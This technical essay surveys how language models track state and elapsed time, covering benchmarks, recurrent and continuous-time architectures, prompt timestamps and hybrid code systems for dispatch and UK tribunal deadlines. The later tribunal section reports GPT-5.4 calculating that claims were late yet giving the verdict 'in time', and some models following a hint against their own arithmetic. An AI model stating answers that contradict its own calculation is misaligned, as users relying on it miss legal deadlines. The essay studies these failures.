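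Open models with general training did even worse. The researchers tested two with 7 billion parameters, the transformer Olmo 3 and Merrill and colleagues' Olmo Hybrid, which has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. They wrote each problem in six ways, including as code, as spreadsheet instructions and as descriptions of people moving between rooms, and counted each model's best result. Both did well at the write-once level, reached about 90% on overwriting, and did no better than guessing on swaps at any length.

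The four frontier models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all did well on the two easier levels. On the two harder ones, they did no better than guessing once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens, probably several hundred to a few thousand assignments. The researchers don't report how much reasoning they allowed or whether the models could run code, and both matter. A model that could run a few lines of Python would get every one of these problems right.

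Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) do report those conditions in *LEAPS*. They tested slightly older frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, at medium reasoning effort and told them not to rely on code. The models had to follow balls under swapped cups, coins moving between piles, or orders in a market. With inputs of 512,000 tokens, they often did no better than simple baselines such as guessing. In tests of open reasoning models on shorter inputs, raising the limit on reasoning from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens sometimes helped, but raising it again to 32,000 did not. One Qwen model was listing the swaps one by one and had reached number 817 when it hit its token limit. A model can track any number of events by writing out its reasoning only if it has the room and time to write them all down.

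A model may not learn everything its architecture makes possible, as Olmo Hybrid shows. Merrill and colleagues trained small networks specifically on variable swaps, and a recurrent network and a hybrid, both with negative eigenvalues, stayed close to perfect at every length tested. Without negative eigenvalues, accuracy at 128 updates fell to 22% for the recurrent network and 36% for the hybrid. The full Olmo Hybrid also has negative eigenvalues, but it scored no better than chance on StateBench's swaps, apparently because ordinary training text does too little to teach a model swaps. The design did help in other ways, since Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3 on a general knowledge test after 49% fewer training tokens.

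In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) found that a network can learn the skill from Python sessions that shuffle five variables and occasionally print some of the values. DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues learned to track the variables in all five training runs and kept working on sequences twice as long as those in training, while a transformer and a DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues failed. In the successful network, a single component in layer 12 consistently set its $\beta$ to about 2. Tracking broke down when the researchers restricted that component to positive eigenvalues, but restricting any other component in the layer had no effect.

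They also identified a problem that arises because most real logs are missing some events. Suppose two crews may or may not have exchanged trucks, and a later message shows where one of them is. A correct tracker gives each possibility a probability, rules out those that the message contradicts, and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. A linear recurrent layer can't rescale as it goes. In one example from Siems and colleagues, the number representing an unconfirmed item halves each time a possible exchange is followed by such a message, until it is too small for the computer to represent. Ordinary code can rescale after each message, but someone must still supply the initial probabilities.

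### Which deadline tasks reach the hard levels

Checking the spill deadline takes very little state tracking. The network stores the time of the alert once and overwrites the current time and the crew's latest position as new messages arrive. A single Gated DeltaNet layer with $\beta = 1$ can hold these values. The network must then test whether $\tau + d \leq 20$, which takes one addition and one comparison of short numbers, and a network of fixed depth can do both. Counting the minutes requires no harder kind of tracking, provided that the counter stops at "more than 20", because further minutes then make no difference. The theorems about hard state tracking therefore don't show that a neural network cannot handle a deadline.

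A model that gets one in ten current values wrong when overwriting old ones is far too unreliable for an emergency service. A line of code that stores the latest timestamp doesn't make that mistake, as long as it receives the right timestamp.

Some time-related tasks reach the third level. One is tracking a deadline that people keep moving relative to its last value ("push it back another five minutes"), at least when the record uses clock times, which start again at midnight. Tracking a stopwatch with a single button for pause and resume is a parity problem, and so is tracking a rota in which two teams alternate and the log records only that a handover took place. Tracking shifts that staff exchange with one another is a fourth-level problem, because finding out who is on call tonight means following every exchange in order.

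Long chains of "before" and "after" are hard for a related reason. To work out whether one task must precede another from hundreds of statements about pairs of tasks, a model has to look for a path through a network of links. Merrill and colleagues also list this type of problem among those that fixed-depth transformers cannot solve at every length if the usual conjectures hold.

The level often depends on how someone chose to write the log. A stopwatch log might record "paused" and "resumed", which are overwrites, or two presses of the same button, which are toggles, even though the stopwatch does the same thing in both cases. If the log gives the new deadline, the new valve position or the name of the person now on call, the model doesn't have to work it out, which is the hard part. Something has to calculate those values first, but the device or database that made the change usually has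 them already.

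## How a model can be told how much time has passed

A log can record every change and still leave out how long ago each message arrived. A language model does no computation between messages, so it can't detect a pause that the log omits. The network receives the same tokens and computes the same probabilities whether a dispatcher asks "Can crew 2 still make it?" one minute or one week after the alert.

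The time therefore has to come from outside the model. Software can write it into the prompt or feed it into the network as a number, and researchers have also built networks whose internal state changes with elapsed time. Writing the time into the prompt is the simplest method and has worked best so far, but models often fail to act on it.

### Whether models can sense time unaided

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* that models have some awareness of passing time because they can link the length of a text to the time it took to write. They showed six open models 300 pairs of chatbot answers of very different lengths and asked which answer had taken longer to generate. Some versions included timestamps, and others included false timestamps that gave the longer answer the shorter time. In the versions with false timestamps, the correct choice was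 the shorter answer, as the timestamps indicated.

| Model | No timestamps | Timestamps that fit the lengths | Timestamps that contradict the lengths | Contradictory timestamps plus token counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.8% | 80.9% | 26.8% | 12.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7% | 76.8% | 47.7% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.8% | 96.6% | 82.5% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.3% | 93.5% | 74.0% | 40.1% |
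| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 87.9% | 99.2% | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| QwQ 32B | 91.5% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.1% |

The last two are reasoning models, and they relied on the clock even when the lengths implied the opposite answer. The others often relied on length, especially when the prompt also gave token counts.

However, comparing the lengths of two finished texts is very different from sensing time. Garikaparthi asked four models which of two tasks would take them longer, using 26 pairs chosen so that simple rules of thumb would fail. The models were right 46% to 58% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. In 11 of the pairs, the task labelled as harder finished sooner, and GPT-5 got only two of those right. The models weren't much more accurate when asked again after doing both tasks, so they seem to have learned little from the work about how long it took.

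In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of GPT-5.1 negotiate a job offer within four to six minutes. The simulation counted time for each message at 150 words a minute, and the prompt explained this, so either copy could have worked out the elapsed time by counting words. When the copies learned the limit only at the start, 12 of 300 negotiations ended in a deal. When every message also gave the seconds remaining, 97 did. With a limit on turns instead of time, at least 98% ended in a deal, so the model could negotiate well enough but did not keep track of the time. Part of the gain from the countdown may come from a sense of urgency, because verbal cues sometimes worked better than a numerical countdown in follow-up tests.

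### Whether models act on a time they can read

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* tested whether timestamps lead a model to check old information again. In each of its 1,864 conversations, an assistant had looked something up, such as a share price or a regulation, and the user then asked a question that depended on it. The researchers varied the time gap before that question, and at least five people judged whether the assistant should look again. The score averages a model's success rate on cases where people wanted a new look-up and cases where they didn't, so guessing gives 50%.

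The best of 18 models scored just over 55% without timestamps, and none exceeded 65% with them. Timestamps made most models look things up more often, whether or not people thought the old result was still good. Fewer than 4% of the Qwen3 models' reasoning texts contained a timestamp. A general reminder that time passes had little effect. Detailed instructions with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but few others. Further training on the human judgements brought large gains in the small open models tested.

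Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and people can reasonably disagree about when a share price is out of date. *Before You Continue* (2026) tests newer models on explicit rules. In one conversation, a user is due to have a tooth out under sedation at 11:30, and the assistant has already said to stop drinking clear fluids two hours before arriving. At 10:05, 35 minutes after that cutoff, the user asks whether to gulp or sip a bottle of water. Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, recommended sipping it steadily.

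Across 13 models, ten of them from 2026, the assistant caught 30.5% of such violations and gave a false warning for about 2% of permitted actions. Claude Opus 5 caught 84.9% but also gave the most false warnings (7%). No other model caught even half of the violations. Yet when asked directly how much time had passed or remained, the models were right 92.4% of the time.

To compare these abilities on the same material, the researchers gave every model 33 more conversations, each in several forms. When a model calculated the time correctly, it still missed the violation in 62% of cases. When the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) stated the elapsed time, the models caught 46% of all the violations they had missed. Other language models graded the replies, and a person who checked a sample agreed with them only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain.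 But the gap between calculating a time and acting on it is much too large for grading errors to explain.

When the researchers removed all the timestamps and the right response was to ask how much time had passed, only 3.7% of replies included that question. If a dispatcher's clock feed failed, most of these models would probably continue without reporting the problem.

### Writing the time into the prompt

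Timestamps in the prompt add a few tokens per message and work with any model, but their position matters. In *Before You Continue*, models caught 36.1% of violations when every message had its own timestamp, but 18.6% when the system prompt gave the current time and the conversation gave the time of the earlier event. Both versions contain enough information to calculate the elapsed time.

Developers of video models have also moved towards written timestamps. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL encoded the time of each frame in the frame's position number. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), this produced very large and widely spaced numbers for long videos, and the model needed training videos at many frame rates to learn the method well. Qwen3-VL instead reads a short text such as "3.0 seconds" before each group of frames, which makes the input slightly longer. *TimeLens* (2025) compared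 several methods for locating events in video and found that text timestamps before each frame worked best.

Software can go further and do some of the reasoning about time for the model. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this helps. In one scenario, a user books a health check for 6 May, returns on 5 June and asks how to plan the evening. The saved notes include advice to fast and rest before the check, but there is no record of whether the user attended. Five models could call a clock tool, and four of them almost always did. Even so, many replies told the user to prepare for the appointment, which had already passed.

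Putting the current date in the prompt reduced such replies from 71 to 28 in 118 matched pairs. Inserting a clock reading before the model began its reply reduced them from 73 to 32 in 124 pairs. When the software also stated whether the appointment date had passed, they fell from 73 to 0 in 123 pairs.

The models had usually made that comparison correctly themselves. In 116 of 346 replies, the model wrote in its reasoning that the date had passed, but its answer still treated the appointment as upcoming. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B produced 111 of these replies. The later DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced none, so developers may be able to fix this fault through training.

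These results suggest that code should supply the conclusion as well as the time. In *Before You Continue*, the system prompt gave the elapsed time but left the model to compare it with the rule, and more than half of the missed violations remained. Su and colleagues supplied the result of the comparison, and the error disappeared, though their simpler task may explain some of the difference. For the spill, "crew 2 can no longer arrive by minute 20" is probably a safer message than "9 minutes have passed", and one line of code can work it out. A correct conclusion can still lead to a new mistake. Once the software had stated that the date was past, about half the replies contained words suggesting that the user had attended, which nobody knew. That count came from simple word matching and included hedged statements.

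In *TIME*, Das (2026) trained Qwen3 models to use timestamps. The training conversations included "ticks", messages that contain only a time and represent silence. On 77 test dialogues involving long gaps, sudden deadlines and impossible dates, the 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 37.4 to 64.8 out of 100. Its reasoning shrank from about 911 tokens per reply to 84, so the gain did not come from longer reasoning.

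A model runs only when something calls it, so timestamps on ordinary messages don't help when no messages arrive. If no crew has left by minute 5 and nobody writes, a timer in ordinary code has to send a tick to call the model.

A prompt timestamp also goes out of date while the model reasons, so an answer that takes seven minutes to produce is based on a time that is seven minutes old. Because the timestamp is ordinary text, a user can contradict it, and the model can overlook it in a long conversation.

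### Feeding elapsed time into the network

Siavoshian and colleagues kept the time out of the text altogether, so that nobody could alter it by editing the prompt. Their system, ChronoState, takes the elapsed time $\tau$ in seconds from an outside clock and turns it into 31 numbers:

$$\chi(\tau) = \left[\sin\tfrac{\tau}{T_1},\ \cos\tfrac{\tau}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \sin\tfrac{\tau}{T_{15}},\ \cos\tfrac{\tau}{T_{15}},\ \log(1+\tau)\right].$$

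The divisors $T_1$ to $T_{15}$ range from 2 seconds to 604,800 seconds, which is a week. Each sine and cosine pair works like a clock hand that turns at its own speed. Between 540 and 541 seconds after an alert, the sine with $T = 2$ jumps from −0.18 to 0.32, while the one with $T = 1{,}024$ moves only from 0.503 to 0.504. Pairs with small divisors therefore separate neighbouring seconds, and those with larger divisors separate minutes, hours and days. The logarithm keeps growing, so unlike the sines and cosines it never repeats.

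At 35 points in the network, these numbers adjust the list of values $h$ that represents each token:

$$h' = h + \alpha \odot (\gamma \odot h + \beta), \qquad \gamma = W^{\gamma}\chi(\tau) + b^{\gamma}, \qquad \beta = W^{\beta}\chi(\tau) + b^{\beta}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two lists. Training sets the tables $W$, the offsets $b$ and the gate $\alpha$. The list $\gamma$ rescales the values, $\beta$ shifts them, and $\alpha$ controls the strength of both changes. For an entry of 2 with $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\beta = 1$, the result is $2 + 0.5 \times (0.4 + 1) = 2.7$. At another time $\gamma$ and $\beta$ would differ, so the same word would have a different representation. The gate starts at zero, so training begins from the original network's behaviour.

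Siavoshian and colleagues froze a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and trained only these parts and some small adapters, which together make up 0.3% of all parameters. The model then answered multiple-choice questions about what to do next, such as whether to reuse stored data, collect the result of a job or declare a deadline missed. The deadline questions follow the same rule as the spill crew's.

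| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct time through the hidden channel | 93.1% |
| Hidden channel set to zero | 55.1% |
| Time taken from a different question | 33.2% |
| Timestamp in the prompt, with training | 98.9% |
| Timestamp in the prompt, without training | 37.4% |
| No time, without training | 37.3% |
| Correct time through the hidden channel, unfamiliar type of question | 50.7% |

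The model uses the hidden time, since giving it a wrong time does more damage than giving it no time. When the wrong time implied a different answer and that answer was among the options, the model chose it in about 90% of cases. A faulty clock would therefore produce wrong actions with no warning. When the prompt and the hidden channel gave different times, the model followed the channel in 91% of cases and had no option to report the conflict.

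Training made more difference than the choice of channel. A timestamp in the prompt barely helped the untrained model, but after training on such timestamps, the model scored nearly six points higher than with the hidden channel.

The unfamiliar questions were about quotas, where the model must decide whether a usage limit has reset. In training, quotas had appeared only in combination with other constraints. The model's 50.7% accuracy is about chance for a choice between waiting and going ahead. Training also used only eight elapsed times between 10 seconds and a week, and accuracy fell to 84% for other times within that range. The network had learned its training cases better than the general rule that an interval ends once enough time has passed.

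Ordinary code scores 100% on these questions because fixed rules generated the answers. Siavoshian and colleagues acknowledge that such simple checks belong in code. They see a use for the hidden channel where elapsed time should influence something harder to write as a rule, such as how the model explains a decision. Even there, they recommend checking the clock and the model's decision from outside the model. On their evidence, a dispatcher has no reason to use the channel for the 20-minute limit.

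### Letting the state change with the clock

The recurrent layers in the previous section update their state only when a token arrives. A continuous-time network has a state that also changes between inputs, according to a differential equation. If the rate of change is $A$ times the state itself and no new input arrives, then after an interval $\Delta$ the state is

$$h(t+\Delta) = \exp(A\Delta)\,h(t).$$

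Suppose the state is a single number that an alert sets to 1, and $A$ is −0.1 per minute. The state falls to 0.90 after one minute, 0.41 after nine and 0.14 after twenty. It is 0.45 at minute 8, the spill crew's latest departure time. These values don't depend on how many messages arrive in between, provided the messages don't change the state. Two five-minute steps each multiply the state by 0.61, which takes it from 1 to 0.37, the same as one ten-minute step.

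This lets the network handle irregular gaps without a separate timestamp in the text. But one decay rate covers only a limited range of gaps. After a day, the number in the example would be about $10^{-63}$, too small for the number formats that neural networks normally use. With a slower rate, the number would last longer but would barely change from one minute to the next. So a practical network needs many rates, much as ChronoState needs many clock hands.

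Neural differential equations replace the fixed rate $A$ with a neural network that computes how fast the state should change:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = f(h(t), x(t)).$$

Here $x(t)$ is the input and $f$ is the trained network. The result usually has no formula, so a numerical solver moves the state forward in small steps to the time needed. Liquid networks are a variant in which the input also changes the decay rate, so the state can fade slowly in quiet periods and respond quickly during an alarm. A solver may need more steps when the state changes fast, which makes its running time harder to predict. This is a problem in a system with deadlines, and some later liquid networks replace the solver with an approximate formula.

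Mamba, the recurrent design that Marín tested, starts from the same mathematics. *Arcee* (2025) derives its update from a continuous-time equation with an interval $\Delta$ between inputs. But Mamba doesn't read $\Delta$ from a clock. As *SeRpEnt* (2025) sets out, it computes a new value from each input:

$$\Delta_t = \text{softplus}(b + w \cdot x_t).$$

The model learns $w$ and $b$ in training, $x_t$ is the layer's representation of the current token, and the softplus function keeps the result positive. *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models* (2026) breaks the state into single numbers, each with its own decay rate $\lambda$. In the exact form of the update, each number is replaced with a weighted average of its old value and the new content, with a weight of $\exp(-\lambda\Delta_t)$ on the old value. With $\lambda = 1$, a step size $\Delta_t$ of 0.01 keeps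 99% of the old value and a step size of 3 keeps 5%. *BabyMamba-HAR* (2026) describes small steps as preserving the past and large ones as encouraging forgetting.

Mamba computes its step size $\Delta$ from the text. This is useful for language because the network can learn to take a tiny step at a filler word and a large one at "crew 2 has left". Ordinary text seldom records when each word arrived, so the network has little data from which to learn real time intervals. $\Delta$ therefore measures how much a token should change the state. Mamba computes the same $\Delta$ whether a message arrives after a minute or a week, as long as the text before it is the same.

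*TIDES* (2026) restores the physical meaning of $\Delta$. It takes $\Delta$ from the timestamps of the observations and makes the decay rate depend on the input, so real gaps affect the state while the input still controls what the network retains. This suits sensor readings that arrive at uneven intervals. An existing Mamba language model would need retraining to use clock readings this way, because it has learned to use $\Delta$ for selecting tokens. Even after retraining, its state would reflect the age of the alert, but the network would still have to find the 20-minute limit in the text and compare the two.

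## Extracting dates from text and calculating deadlines in code

Code can compare the age of an alert with a 20-minute limit in one line, but it first needs the time of the alert, which a dispatch system may have on file. Legal deadlines are harder because the dates are scattered through prose, and the documents often don't state the deadline. An explicit state tracker records such dates outside the model. Each entry holds a fact, its date, the source of the date and, if the date was calculated, the dates it depends on. A model or a tool writes the entries, and ordinary code reads them.

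Zhyrko, Verberne and Han (2026), in *Time as Structure*, built such a tracker and tested it on deadlines in UK employment law. A language model reads the documents, and code calculates the deadlines. The code's arithmetic was almost always correct, but the system often failed to find the event that starts the time limit. In those cases it usually declined to answer.

### One deadline, step by step

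Until recently, an employee claiming unfair dismissal had "three months beginning with the effective date of termination". That date is usually the last day of notice, or the day of dismissal if there was no notice. Because it counts as the first day, Acas advises people in *Employment tribunal time limits* to add three calendar months and subtract one day. Acas is the public conciliation service that people must contact before bringing most claims. Section 207B of the Employment Rights Act 1996 excludes the conciliation period from the time limit, from the day after they contact Acas up to and including the day they receive its certificate. If the deadline would still fall between the first contact and one month after they receive the certificate, it moves to the end of that period.

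The dates below come from the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Luton Borough Council v Haque* (2018), set out as a state tracker might hold them.

| Entry | Value | Source or dependency |
|---|---|---|
| End of employment | 20 June 2016 | Judgment |
| Contact with Acas | 22 July | Judgment |
| Acas certificate | 22 August | Judgment |
| Limit before conciliation | 19 September | End of employment + 3 months − 1 day |
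| Days not counted | 31 | 23 July to 22 August |
| Final limit | 20 October | 19 September + 31 days |
| Claim | 18 October | Judgment |

The claim was in time by two days. Code that treated three months as 90 days would have put the earlier limit at 17 September, two days too soon. At month ends, the order of the steps can also change the result. Three months after 30 November 2023 would be 30 February 2024, which software usually moves back to 29 February, and subtracting a day then gives 28 February. Subtracting the day first gives 29 November, and adding three months to that gives 29 February. The programmer has to determine which order the law requires.

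The dispute in *Luton* was also about the order in which to apply two rules. The employer applied the one-month rule to the original limit of 19 September, which made the deadline 22 September and the claim 26 days late. The judge held that the excluded days are added first. This moves the limit to 20 October, more than a month after the certificate, so the one-month rule has no effect.

In the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *C Raison v DF Capital Bank Ltd & Ors* (2025), conciliation had begun before the job ended. Lower tribunals had disagreed about whether all the days of conciliation extend the time limit in such cases or only those after the job ends. The judge decided that only the days after the job ends count, which made the claim three days late, though it would have been in time if all the days had counted.

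The code must also use the correct version of the rule. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, most limits rose to six months on 1 October 2026, but only where the period starts from an event on or after that date. A one-day error in the event date can therefore move the deadline by about three months. Without any extension for conciliation, the deadline for a dismissal on 30 September 2026 is 29 December, while the deadline for one on 1 October is 31 March 2027.

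### From a document to a usable record

Zhyrko and colleagues store the record as a temporal dependency graph. Each node is a fact with a name, a role such as "start" or "duration", and a date if the document gives one. An additive link sets one date equal to another plus a stated period, as with the limit before conciliation in the table. It keeps the period in the document's own units, so "three months" stays three calendar months whatever the start date. An ordering link records only that one event came before another, so code can't calculate a date from it.

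They compared two ways of extracting the graph from 41 contracts. One used older language software, which tags dates, applies grammar rules to decide their roles, and links two dates if the gap between them matches a duration stated somewhere in the document. The other used a language model to return facts and links from each contract in a fixed format. The older software worked out 486 calendar dates and found 11 links, while the model worked out 95 dates and found 92 links. Only nine of the software's links and ten of the model's were complete enough to calculate with. When checked against the text, one of the software's nine and three of the model's ten were correct. The model's three correct links all came from sentences that named the starting event next to the period, such as "within one month after the entry into force".

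The period lengths were rarely inconsistent. Zhyrko and colleagues conclude that the errors on contracts come from choosing the wrong starting event, but their audit only partly supports this. They classify just one of the 15 faulty links as a wrong anchor, because it counted 21 days from the date of a letter instead of from the entry into force. They classify the other 14 as spurious. Some of those also started from the wrong event, but others joined a period to an unrelated date.

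For a tribunal claim, the same extraction step takes the length of the period and the name of the event that starts it from the statute. A program then has to match the statute's "effective date of termination" to the judgment's "dismissal", using synonyms drawn from the statutes and ignoring listed procedural events. For each statute, a person confirms once how to count the period, for example whether to include the first day.

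If no fact matches, or several facts with different dates do, the program gives no deadline and reports why, so that a person knows what to look for. Dates conflict in *Raison*, where the summary gives 11 February 2023 as the start of conciliation and the main text gives 13 February. The job ended on 17 February, so under the judge's ruling the deadline is 27 May either way. A program could calculate the deadline from each date and withhold it only if the results differed.

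Abstention helps only with problems that the program can detect. In a pilot on three Dutch and EU immigration documents, a legal professional found that all 18 extracted entries were correct but six relevant dates were missing. The tool's own check had flagged two of the six. The tool had also counted one deadline from the date of a decision without stating that assumption, although the legal period starts at notification.

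### When someone corrects a date

Suppose the employee in *Luton* turns out to have lost his job on 1 August, while conciliation was under way. Three months less a day now ends on 31 October. Following *Raison*, only the 21 days from 2 to 22 August extend the limit, instead of the original 31, so the deadline is 21 November. Moving the old deadline by the same 42 days as the dismissal would give 1 December, ten days too late. The code has to rerun the whole rule, so the record must keep the inputs as well as the result.

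To test corrections, Zhyrko and colleagues generated chains of two or three dependent dates, replaced the starting date, and asked for the rest. Their code got every chain right. A small version of Google's Gemma 4 got 90% to 97% right, depending on the type of chain. Llama 3.1 8B never exceeded 10% and mostly repeated the old dates.

Memory systems for AI agents often lack this kind of updating. According to *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026), Zep can mark a fact as no longer valid, but only one link at a time. If a project's deadline changes, the meetings and assignments that depend on it are not updated.

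Keeping old values in the model's input also causes errors. *Ground Truth First* (2026) reports 72 correct answers out of 81 when the memory held dated versions of each fact, compared with 79 when it kept the history in prose. The dated versions had reintroduced outdated values into the model's input. Old dates may be needed for an audit, but they are usually unnecessary for answering questions about the present.

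Where code can't calculate the new value, it can still warn that the old one may be wrong. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does this for coding agents. The software counts the edits to each file and records the count whenever the agent reads the file. If the count has since risen, the agent sees a note that what it read may be out of date.

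### From generated questions to real judgments

The correction chains were part of a set of 210 generated questions. The code answered all 210 correctly, while Gemma scored 78% and Llama 20%. The questions test only the arithmetic, because they state every fact so plainly that there is almost nothing to extract.

The real cases came from six appeal judgments from 2025 and 2026. One judgment involved two statutes, so there were seven rulings in total. When people supplied verified facts, the code matched six of the seven rulings and all three dates the judges stated. The seventh ruling was that the claim was in time, but the judgment left out the conciliation dates, so the code calculated the limit before conciliation and reported that those dates were missing.

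Zhyrko and colleagues also gave language models the judgments and the rules and asked for the deadline directly, after removing any sentences that revealed it. The best model, GPT-5.4, got three of seven verdicts and three of six deadlines right. This comparison favours the code, since people had already extracted the information it needed from the text.

In two of its seven responses, GPT-5.4 correctly calculated that the claim was late but gave the verdict "in time". Across three sizes of the model, the verdict contradicted a correct calculation in six of 21 responses, each time calling a late claim "in time". This error is more harmful than the reverse, because someone who trusts the verdict may miss the deadline.

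The model may have settled on a verdict before doing the arithmetic, because the output format put the verdict first. It may equally have worked out the answer first and then misreported it, and the data don't show which happened. The judgments also contained a hint, because people appeal against rulings they lost. In one case, two models gave the verdict the hint suggested, even though their own arithmetic contradicted it.

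Code can prevent this kind of contradiction by deriving the verdict from the two dates. Making a model's answers consistent is less useful. Zhyrko and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 six related questions about each of the seven cases. When they asked each question separately, the model contradicted itself in four cases. Asking all six in one request removed the contradictions, but correct verdicts fell from five to four.

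They then ran the whole system without human help on two versions of each judgment, using two extraction models. It answered in 14 of the 28 runs and abstained in the rest. Twelve of the answers had the right verdict, but only nine of those also had the right number of days. In one of the other three, the model mistook a workplace grievance for the claim and started the period 206 days too early, though this did not change the verdict.

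### 427 altered cases from six judgments

For a larger test, Zhyrko and colleagues moved the starting event in each of the seven rulings one day at a time through the 61 dates around the point where the verdict changes. They moved the earlier events with it to keep the story consistent. Code calculated the right verdict for each of the resulting 427 cases. Gemma either extracted the facts for the code or answered directly.

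The hybrid system answered 286 of the 427 cases. It got 90.2% of those right, while Gemma alone got 61.2%. With abstentions counted as errors, the hybrid scored 60.4% over all 427 cases and Gemma alone scored 64.6%. The hybrid abstained when the program could not determine the facts it needed. Gemma alone scored 71.6% on these cases, higher than on the cases the hybrid answered.

Counting abstentions as errors treats "I can't tell" as no better than telling someone that a late claim is in time. If Gemma had answered the 141 cases on which the hybrid abstained, the combination would have been right in 359 cases, or 84%. But 40 of those 141 answers would have been wrong, with nothing to distinguish them from the correct ones. Sending the 141 cases to a lawyer instead would be slower but probably safer.

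The table counts correct answers on the cases that both methods answered. The letters stand for the six judgments.

| Ruling | Cases answered by both | Hybrid correct | Gemma alone correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first statute | 60 | 59 | 28 |
| A, second statute | 60 | 59 | 34 |
| B | 49 | 49 | 25 |
| C | 55 | 55 | 54 |
| D | 41 | 17 | 16 |
| E | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| F | 7 | 5 | 6 |

The 61 versions of each ruling are nearly identical apart from their dates, so a system that picks the wrong event in the original usually picks it in all of them. Zhyrko and colleagues therefore treat the sample size as seven and report no significance test. Two of the seven rulings come from the same judgment, so even seven overstates the number of independent cases. The hybrid was right 83 more times than Gemma overall, but judgments A and B account for 80 of those, and the two methods were almost level on the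 other four judgments.

This test also can't detect a misread statute, because the same code produced both the hybrid's answers and the answer key. If the programmers had adopted the employer's reading in *Luton*, the code would have calculated 22 September for both, and the test would have marked the answer correct. Only real rulings can expose such a mistake, and judges had stated dates in just three of the seven.

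The results also don't show that the graph was necessary, because the hybrid differs from direct answering in several ways. Zhyrko and colleagues acknowledge that a plain list of dates with the same code might work as well on the tribunal cases. They expect the graph to matter more when a correction has to be applied to many dependent dates.

### When the anchor is a legal judgment

When the model had extracted the right anchor, the hybrid was correct in 98.3% of the altered cases it answered. With the wrong anchor it scored 53.8%, about the same as guessing. So most of the remaining error in the tribunal cases came from extracting the wrong anchor.

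Reading the text more accurately would fix some of these mistakes. In one run, the model used the dismissal date that the employee had argued for, although the tribunal had rejected it. Other anchor dates depend on a tribunal's judgment. The time limit for a discrimination claim runs from the last act in a series, and only a tribunal can decide which acts belong to the series. In one case, all four models that answered directly placed the end of the series 206 days away from the tribunal's date. The appeal court described the tribunal's choice as "clearly open to it", so the models' date may also have been defensible. A program can calculate the deadline for each candidate date and show a lawyer how the choice changes it, but no fact in the text settles which date is right.

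*Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026), which proposes checking legal reasoning with formal code, suggests deadline calculations as an example of law with no room for competing interpretations. That is true of the arithmetic, but not of the order of the rules in *Luton*, the days to exclude in *Raison* or the end of the series here. The spill rule avoids most of these problems because it counts from the alert, which a machine can timestamp.

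### A record that tools write

Many business systems have anchors of this easier kind. In *LedgerAgent*, Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues (2026) built a state record for customer-service agents that look up orders, bookings and accounts in a database. Whenever a look-up succeeds, code copies the result to a fixed place in the record, so no model has to extract the facts from prose. The model sees the record at every turn, and in most of the tests code also checked proposed changes against it.

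In one test, a customer wanted to cancel a basic economy booking. The airline allowed this only within 24 hours of booking or in a few other circumstances, none of which applied. The record had a field for the booking date, so the code could check that the 24 hours had passed without needing a matching program to identify which event started the period. It blocked the cancellation.

The record changes only when the agent looks something up again, even if the agent has changed the data itself. This keeps assumptions out of the record, but an entry can be out of date until the next look-up.

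With the record and the checks, the model Kimi K2.5 completed 70.6% of retail tasks, up from 57.5%. The share it completed in all four attempts rose from 24.6% to 41.2%. In the telecoms tests, where the customer could also change the state of the service, the single-attempt success rate fell for all three models reported, with Kimi K2.5's dropping from 90.8% to 76.5%. Uddin and colleagues don't explain the drop, but they classify 98.7% of the telecoms failures with the record as required actions that the agent never took, omissions that checking proposed actions can't prevent.

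## Testing whether a set of time limits can all be met

A tribunal claim has one deadline, so code can check it with a single date comparison. A dispatcher usually has to meet several limits at once, and they can conflict even when each looks reasonable. Suppose the spill crew needs at least 9 minutes to get ready and at least 12 to drive, and must arrive within 20 minutes of the alert. The crew can satisfy any two of these limits but not all three. A person can work this out mentally for three limits but would need a systematic method for three hundred.

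### Limits as arrows between events

Dechter, Meiri and Pearl (1991), in *Temporal constraint networks*, set out the method that most later work builds on, now known as the simple temporal network. Each event is a point in time, and each limit is a maximum on the gap between two points:

$$t_j - t_i \leq w.$$

A minimum is the same thing in the opposite direction. "At least 12 minutes from departure to arrival" becomes "departure minus arrival is at most −12". If $A$ is the time of the alert, $D$ the departure and $S$ the arrival on site, the three limits are

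$$S - A \leq 20, \qquad D - S \leq -12, \qquad A - D \leq -9.$$

In the graph, every event is a node and every limit is an arrow from $i$ to $j$ with weight $w$. The arrows here form a cycle from the alert to the arrival, then to the departure and back to the alert. When the limits are added up, the left-hand side is zero because every term cancels, and the right-hand side is $20 - 12 - 9 = -1$. The limits therefore require $0 \leq -1$, so no schedule can meet them all.

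Any cycle with a negative total produces a contradiction like this. Conversely, if no cycle is negative, a schedule exists. The proof, which Dechter and colleagues credit to earlier work on graphs, constructs one. Let $d_i$ be the length of the shortest path from the starting event to event $i$, counting weights as lengths. An arrow of weight $w$ from $i$ to $j$ gives a route to $j$ of length $d_i + w$, so $d_j \leq d_i + w$. This rearranges to the original limit, $d_j - d_i \leq w$. Scheduling each event $i$ at time $d_i$ therefore satisfies every limit.

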